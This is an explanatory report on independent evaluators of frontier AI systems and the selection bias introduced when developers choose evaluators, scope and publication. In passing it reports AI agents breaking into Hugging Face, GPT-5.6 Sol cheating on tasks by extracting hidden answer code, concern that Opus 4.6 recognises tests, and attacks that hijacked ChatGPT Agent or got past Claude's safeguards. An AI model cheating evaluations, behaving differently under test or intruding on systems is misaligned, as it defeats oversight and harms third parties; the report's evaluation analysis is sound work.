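# Agreed independent evaluators for frontier AI systems and the problem of selection bias

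## What is an independent evaluator, and where can selection bias enter?

An independent AI evaluator is a person or organisation outside the company that builds an AI system (the developer) who tests the system or examines the developer's safety practices, and reports a judgement. Such evaluators work mainly on frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, though the category has no exact boundary. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (published before it took that name in February 2025), gives a working rule of testing systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones on general-purpose capabilities, with the computing power used in training as one rough guide to which these will be. The institute admits that this rule could miss other systems that pose a risk.

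Developers also test their own systems, usually with better access to the relevant material than an outsider gets. Still, *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, treats self-assessment as unlikely to be enough, because a company may judge itself more forgivingly than an outsider would. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, likewise complained in a keynote that companies write the tests and then grade themselves, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Bringing in an outsider only partly solves this problem, because some of the bias returns if the developer chooses the outsider.

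### Four kinds of evaluation

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party AI assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system. The term covers at least four different jobs, and a good result in one supports few conclusions about the others.

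In model testing, the evaluator gives the system questions and tasks and records what it can do. The AI Security Institute runs automated question sets and asks the system to find a hidden string of text on a target computer. It also has specialists try to get harmful help from the model, and it runs studies comparing people who have the AI's assistance with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute plans on one to two weeks for an automated round, including the report, and several weeks for the most intensive testing.

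An evaluator reviewing a risk report checks whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that its system is safe enough. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes this "evidence analysis" from the "fact generation" of model testing, and thinks the two require quite different skills. He also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter for judging risk, so the evaluator will mostly reason from facts the developer supplied.

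An audit of practices examines the company, since a model can pass every test even if the company's staff ignore internal warnings. NTIA says auditors should ask, among other things, whether processes and controls work as the developer claims, whether anyone monitors the system regularly, and whether a decision-maker with real power who was not directly involved in building the system reviews it internally.

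An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of frontier systems, to analyse the event. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and limited the analysis to 7–13 July. METR had argued for a much wider investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants investigators to establish which models took part and under what safeguards, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Such an investigation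 could take weeks or months.

Some outside work falls under none of these headings. For example, a developer might bring in a biosecurity specialist to help design its internal tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls this "supplementation". The specialist adds expertise but doesn't provide an outside judgement.

### Who does the work

Government institutes such as the AI Security Institute can draw on state knowledge of security threats, some of it highly sensitive. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cooperate on evaluation methods. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

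METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. It marks most of its published evaluations as partnerships. The three model evaluations it marks as having no company involvement are all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

Commercial firms, such as the software security company Trail of Bits, sell reviews as a service. NTIA cites Trail of Bits' comments for the point that auditing in other fields depends on independence. Academic groups more often supply methods. For example, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a Carnegie Mellon framework for assessing how people build AI systems of all kinds and what outcomes those systems produce.

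The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. With so few candidates, a developer can easily learn how each one tends to work.

### One evaluation, from draft to publication

In February and March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on "sabotage risk" from its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives dates for most of the steps.

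| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | On 11 February Anthropic sent an unredacted draft to a small team at METR, which had reviewed a pilot report in 2025 | Anthropic offered, METR accepted |
| Terms | The two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement | Both |
| Questions | Anthropic's draft defined the risk and set out eight pathways to it; METR graded each claim on its reasoning, on the information behind it and on whether METR agreed | Anthropic framed the claims, METR the grades |
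| Evidence | METR asked for more detail on over two dozen points; Anthropic replied and shared a draft of its own internal review | METR chose what to ask, Anthropic what to hand over |
| Revision | METR sent its draft review on 25 February; Anthropic changed its report and returned it on 3 March; METR updated the review | Each side, for its own text |
| Publication review | METR submitted both versions of its review on 4 March; Anthropic could redact sensitive passages or veto publication | Anthropic |
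| Publication | METR published both versions on 12 March | METR, once Anthropic had cleared them |

No regulator, customer or other outside party appears in METR's account of any step.

METR ultimately agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it objected that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave accordingly. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees. Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, and METR published both versions, so readers can see which. The publication review changed little; METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR has said it wants future reviews of this kind to cover only redactions, with no general veto.

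### Selection bias and its three entry points

Selection bias is a systematic error in the findings that comes from how someone chose the evaluator, the evidence or the published results. A more exact version needs a comparison. Let *F* be a finding, for instance the estimated chance that a system will help a user with a forbidden task. Write E[*F* | actual choice] for the average finding, over many repetitions, when people choose as they really do, and E[*F* | blind choice] for the average when somebody picks from the same candidates with no regard to what each would lead to. Then:

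selection bias = E[*F* | actual choice] − E[*F* | blind choice]

Suppose that half of the qualified evaluators would put the chance at 2% and half at 6%. A blind choice gives 4% on average. A developer that always ends up with someone from the lower half gets 2%, so the bias is minus two percentage points. Repeating the exercise would reduce random error but not this bias, because the same choice recurs. The formula deliberately excludes any mistake that every candidate makes, since it cancels in the subtraction. Such a mistake is a weakness of the science, and changing who chooses the evaluator will not fix it.

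The bias can enter through the choice of who evaluates. *A developer knows from published work that one laboratory usually rates systems as low-risk and another usually does not, and it hires the milder one. The laboratory works honestly and reports exactly what it believes, and the public never learns what the stricter one would have written.*

It can also enter through the evidence that the evaluator sees. *A developer invites its staff to volunteer for interviews, and the engineers with the most serious worries are too busy to come forward. Those who do come tell the truth, and the evaluator correctly reports that nobody it met had raised an alarm.*

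Something close to this situation has occurred, though with no sign that it distorted the result. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that METR wanted to check Anthropic's written answers against what employees believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of writing, METR had managed one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistency in it, but one interview is weak evidence either way. The same review contains a clearer case of honest but incomplete evidence. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that outsiders read for signs of bad intent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reviewer who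 had not asked would have been left with the misleading first answer.

A limit on scope (the questions, systems and period that an evaluation covers) works in a similar way. METR and Redwood could examine only seven days of the Hugging Face affair for OpenAI. Such limits can be reasonable, since a narrow investigation gets basic facts to the public sooner, but the findings apply only to those seven days. Developers may also gain by disclosing little. Buck points out that if an evaluator fills gaps in its information with a best guess, a developer whose safety is surprisingly poor benefits from withholding that information.

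The last way in is through publication. *A developer commissions four evaluations of one system under contracts that let it decide which to release, and it releases the two that found least. Both are accurate, and readers take them for the whole record.*

Anthropic's veto over the 2026 review was a power of this kind, though METR did publish the review. A veto matters even if nobody has used it, because readers who see only the published reviews cannot tell whether others were blocked. Changes between drafts raise a milder version of the problem. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Much of the drop reflects real improvements Anthropic had made to its report, and METR disclosed the earlier counts in a footnote.

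Evaluators can also introduce selection bias by choosing which results to stress after they have seen them. The AI Security Institute guards against this by writing down its methods, its scoring and the general form its results will take before it starts work on the model, which is known as preregistration.

### Independent, impartial, competent and agreed

An evaluator is independent if it has no stake in the outcome, impartial if it does not lean towards one answer before seeing the evidence, and competent if it can find out what it sets out to. People often use "independent" as general praise for an evaluator, but the word is more useful if it keeps only the first of these meanings.

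An evaluator can be independent, impartial or competent without being the other two. A retired judge who has no money or friends in the industry, is certain that the dangers of AI are invented and has never run a test is independent, but neither impartial nor competent. A payroll clerk at the developer who holds stock options and knows nothing about machine learning is neither independent nor competent, but is impartial if they have no opinion about the system and are willing to follow the evidence. The engineer who led the training, owns shares and is convinced that the system is safe is competent, but neither independent nor impartial.

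Real cases are less clear-cut. Anthropic released an internal review of its pilot report alongside METR's review. Anthropic's reviewers had the expertise and access, but their employer had an interest in the answer. Their employment alone does not show whether they were biased. METR is outside the company and unpaid, but it needs developers' continued cooperation for much of its work, which gives it a weaker stake. Buck says that Redwood depends less on such relationships and could survive losing them.

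Unlike the other terms on the list, "agreed" describes how the evaluator is chosen. It means that neither the developer nor the outside party that shares the choice can name the evaluator alone. An evaluator that the developer picked alone may still be independent, impartial and competent.

Both sides need to agree on the evaluator even when it has the other three qualities, because impartial experts differ in their methods. Anthropic argued in its pilot report that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR thought it plausible that a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, could get the model to do hour-long software tasks reliably. An evaluator that habitually spends heavily on drawing out a model's abilities will report a higher ceiling than one that does not, even if both are impartial. A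 developer that knows evaluators' habits can therefore get the ceiling it wants by choosing the evaluator. A regulator that wants an alarming result can do the same if it appoints the evaluator alone, which is why the definition requires both sides to agree.

The outside party might be a regulator whose approval the developer needs, a court hearing a claim against it, an insurer setting a premium, a large customer, another state that has signed an AI treaty, or a company that has suffered harm. Hugging Face, for example, could have had a say in who investigated the July attack, but it was OpenAI that asked METR and Redwood. These parties would not all want the same evaluator, since an insurer cares about the losses it must pay for, while another state may care mostly about military uses. Some would also be a weaker check than others. For example, a customer in which the developer holds a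 large investment could formally agree to an evaluator but would have no reason to refuse a lenient one.

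## Who picks the evaluators of frontier AI systems now?

Developers mostly pick their own evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought evaluators inside the company in 2026, and each chose its own. According to Reuters, experts have called this a concern for the evaluators' independence. The appointments differ in who pays, who sets the scope and what the evaluator may publish.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes both go back to 12 September 2026. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI said days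 later that they should have editorial independence.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing whether they act as intended, and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. When it named Accenture, Anthropic admitted that it had yet to settle many of the details and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

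Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer government or a common pool to fund evaluators in the long run, and that until such a system exists it plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. The agreement is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can do the same job for other developers.

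Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture to help large companies move from trying out AI to using it throughout their work. The partners set up a joint business group around Anthropic's Claude models and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on them. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in the success of the models that its subsidiary will evaluate, and both companies could lose customers if the subsidiary reported a damaging finding about Claude.

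None of this shows that Faculty's staff will be lenient. Anthropic said Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would help with the work, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. But according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, on the day of the announcement more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking, among other things, that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition.

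### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page document includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

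Reuters reports that the Accord does not specify how companies should conduct the evaluations. If so, a signatory could keep its promise by using an evaluator it chose and paid itself. OpenAI seems to read the Accord this way. When it announced its own assessors in November, it wrote that the work supported its commitments under the Accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

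### The October bargaining over publication

Meanwhile, the developers and the evaluators were negotiating over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

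Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

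The claims about the talks rest on unnamed sources, but Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly ask their contractors for such terms, but the terms cause more trouble in a safety evaluation, because a fact that the developer regards as a trade secret may also be evidence about risk. For example, an evaluator might need to describe how a company trained its model to reason in order to explain why the model conceals its intentions, and a rival might want the same details.

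Evaluators had already accepted various terms from OpenAI. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to one of METR's recommendations. The removal did not change METR's conclusions, but it left readers with less evidence about that response.

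In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted nonpublic information. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. However, they also said they had been wary of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. An evaluator with a legal right to investigate would have had less reason to worry about this.

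In a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what was redacted. These terms gave OpenAI more control over the results than the practice it described in October, although METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

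### METR at Anthropic, and the three tiers

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers, and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment staff, except to a few things such as customer data and model architecture.

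METR's publication rights are stronger than they were in March, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic cannot stop the embedded team from publishing its findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

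Anthropic said in September that METR would pay for its own possible role, AFP reported. METR can afford to do so. Its *Updates* reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

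Anthropic is placing its evaluators in three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

- At the first level, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public.
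- At the third, the evaluator also has employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second. METR is the only member so far.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. It says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited rights. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

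This system lets Anthropic choose which evaluators to promote as well as which to appoint. A first-level evaluator writes its report knowing that Anthropic must approve the text and will then decide whether to offer the evaluator a larger role. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for starting slowly, since a newcomer might misunderstand how its models work and publish a serious error. But Anthropic could correct errors by commenting on a draft, without being able to block it. It could also let a newcomer publish freely while limiting what the newcomer sees.

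The same announcement gave four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Anthropic wrote these conditions and also decides who meets them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that independence means holding no shares in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture counts as financially independent depends on how much it relies on its Claude business. SecureBio does not yet have the freedom to publish.

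### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, while it was still negotiating with its future assessors. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking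 too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a 9 October statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding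 them.

The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* relays a later report that connects the dismissals to a suspected leak about OpenAI's Astra model. Company security officers reportedly found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for some conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". All three deny the leak. OpenAI has spoken of a pattern of misconduct but has not published details.

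Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. Both accounts might be partly right, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about how to do it. But employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid evaluators altogether, whatever OpenAI intended. Wang said she worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but that has not happened so far, and OpenAI named METR among its assessors six weeks later.

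### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. It wrote that each engagement starts from an agreed scope, though that agreement is between OpenAI and the assessor. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

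METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but for now it cannot extend the assessment to the rest of OpenAI's training. As the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still awaits agreement on its scope.

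Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. It plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions.

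Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and no document records it. OpenAI could keep the engineer's statement out of the report, and readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over whether testimony about its conduct is published.

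Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. It cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Its role is therefore closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to outside evaluation, and thezvi likens it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

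Critics quoted by Boise State Public Radio object more to the terms of the assessments than to the choice of assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi thinks OpenAI picked four good organisations, but points out that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

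### Other developers and the government institutes

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord. METR names Google DeepMind and Meta among its past partners in pilot risk assessments. Those pilots and xAI's gifts of access and free usage are smaller commitments than hosting an embedded team. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

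METR has also tried a format in which developers have less control over timing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about their abilities, use and monitoring. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report. The exercise assesses companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to recur periodically, regardless of model releases. Companies therefore have less opportunity to invite the evaluator only when they expect a good result, although they can still decline to take part.

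Government institutes work under voluntary agreements. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release. In 2024 it and its British counterpart together tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (FedScoop, *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*). The published results included a finding unwelcome to Anthropic, that certain attacks got the model to give answers its safeguards should have prevented.

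OpenAI has also worked with both institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. By combining these flaws with an attack on the AI itself, CAISI succeeded about half the time in taking control of the computer systems the agent was using. A developer that signs such an agreement gets the government's own specialists and cannot choose more lenient ones under the agreement, though it can decline to sign.

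### Which arrangements count as agreed selection?

The table sets out the main arrangements. A dash marks payment terms that are missing from the press coverage cited for that appointment.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The two companies; details open in September | Details open in September; rights more limited than METR's in October |
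| METR at Anthropic, third tier | Anthropic | METR | METR, within limits on access | METR; Anthropic can redact within set categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic | — | Narrow review of one chapter of Anthropic's report | Anthropic must approve |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR | The two agree on the training run; METR sets priorities within it | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
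| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | — | The two agree on four claims | Apollo, after redactions; limits on staff testimony |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | — | The two agree on a set of OpenAI's tests | Transluce, after redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | — | The two agree on help with training runs | Goodfire, after redactions; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |
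| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR ran it; each developer chose whether to join | METR | METR | METR, once developers had cleared non-public facts |
| US and UK government institutes | Developer and government, by voluntary agreement | Government | Developer and institute | The institutes published the 2024 joint results |

None of the appointments at Anthropic and OpenAI is agreed selection, because no outside party could have rejected the evaluator. METR and the others did have to accept the job, and an evaluator that a developer badly wants can negotiate better terms before accepting. METR may have obtained its publication rights at Anthropic this way. But the evaluator's consent is no substitute for an outside party's, because a lenient evaluator would consent too.

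The agreements with government institutes come closest to agreed selection, because a test goes ahead only if the developer and the government both want it. However, these agreements give the government no say over which other evaluators a developer appoints, so a developer that disliked the institute's work could rely on those others instead. Anthropic could make its next appointment an agreed one by giving CAISI, for instance, the right to reject the evaluator Anthropic proposes.

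## How does the choice of evaluator bias what is found?

The choice of evaluator can bias the findings in four ways. A developer can pick an evaluator who already favours it (sorting). An evaluator can soften its report in the hope of repeat work or future access. An evaluator's judgement can also drift towards the side that engaged it, even without any thought of reward (allegiance). Finally, a developer can drop an evaluator after a bad result and look for another, or publish only the results it likes.

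These sources of bias need different remedies. An evaluator chosen for its leanings may write the same report for any client, so a ban on favours will not change what it writes. Paying evaluators from a common fund gives them less reason to please a developer in the hope of repeat work, but the developer can still choose one whose leanings suit it. An evaluator that has gradually come to share its client's views may sincerely believe it is neutral.

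### Sorting among honest evaluators

Suppose several evaluators are equally skilled and completely honest, but some read ambiguous evidence more leniently than others. Each evaluator's leaning is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where a positive number means lenient. If somebody picks one without knowing the leanings, the chosen evaluator's leaning is 0 on average. If the developer knows the leanings and picks the most lenient of *n* candidates, the average is *m(n)*, the expected maximum of *n* draws.

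In practice the developer has to guess the leanings from published work, past dealings and gossip. Let the guesses have the same spread as the true leanings, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. A candidate with a guessed leaning of *g* then has a true leaning of ρ*g* on average, so:

expected leaning of the chosen evaluator = ρ × *m(n)*

| Candidates | Developer knows the leanings (ρ = 1) | Developer guesses moderately well (ρ = 0.5) |
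|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |

An evaluator's leaning shifts the finding by the size of the leaning multiplied by the spread of evaluators' conclusions. Suppose that qualified evaluators put the chance that a system will help with a forbidden task at 4% on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Without anyone lying, a developer that knows exactly what each of five candidates would conclude, and picks the most favorable, will get a finding of about 1.7% on average. A developer that can guess their conclusions moderately well will get about 2.8%.

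A shortage of evaluators gives little protection against sorting, because a choice between only two already produces about half the bias of a choice among five. A larger market of AI evaluators may bring the expertise and capacity its supporters usually hope for, but it would also increase this bias if the developer still chooses alone. The bias disappears only if the evaluators hardly differ, the developer cannot tell them apart, or the developer does not choose on leniency.

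The last of these conditions may sometimes hold. A developer might want a strict evaluator to find its own mistakes, or because the public will trust a strict evaluator's approval more. Anthropic and OpenAI both appointed METR after it had published criticism of their work, which suggests they weren't looking for the most lenient evaluator.

### How much room evaluators have to differ

Sorting matters only if competent evaluators can reach different results from the same system. METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that they can. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. This was difficult because the model often cheated, and did so more than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that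 gave the expected answer.

The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

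The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

An honest evaluator could defend any of the three scoring rules. An attempt that breaks the task's rules can count as a failure because the model has not done the task. It can count as a success because the model might have been able to do the task properly if it had tried, so a failure may understate its ability. Discarding such attempts avoids both judgements, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A developer that wanted a low figure could hire an evaluator whose usual rule produces one.

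METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. It based its safety judgement on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The three figures also come from one evaluator applying three rules, so they show the range of defensible answers. The actual spread among evaluators could be much smaller if most follow METR's standard method.

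In one case from forensic psychology, experts' choices among accepted methods did follow the side they worked for. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts who assess sex offenders for American courts. The experts use the Static-99R to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend, and must choose which comparison group and time span to report. According to a summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, experts who usually worked for the defence tended to favour five-year reoffending rates for ordinary offenders, which make the risk look low, while those who usually worked for the prosecution tended to favour ten-year rates for high-risk offenders. As with the rules for scoring cheating, practitioners accept each of these options.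 The survey cannot determine whether lawyers hired experts who already had these habits or whether the experts acquired them on the job.

Experts also sort themselves by choosing whom to work for. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) analysed answers from 206 forensic psychologists in American jurisdictions with the death penalty about their attitudes to the penalty and which side they would work for in a capital case. About 68% would work for any of the defence, the prosecution or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would work only for the defence, or only for the defence and the court, and this group opposed the death penalty most strongly. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. Those who refused all capital cases also opposed the penalty more than those who would work for any side, so the willing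 experts were more favourable to it than the profession as a whole.

AI evaluators could sort themselves in the same way. A researcher who thinks nobody should build more capable systems may refuse to work with a developer, and so may one who dislikes nondisclosure agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it. The formula for selection bias in the first section does not capture any of this, because it compares the actual choice with a blind choice from the same candidates. If the strictest people never become candidates, a blind choice will miss them too.

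### The hope of repeat work or access

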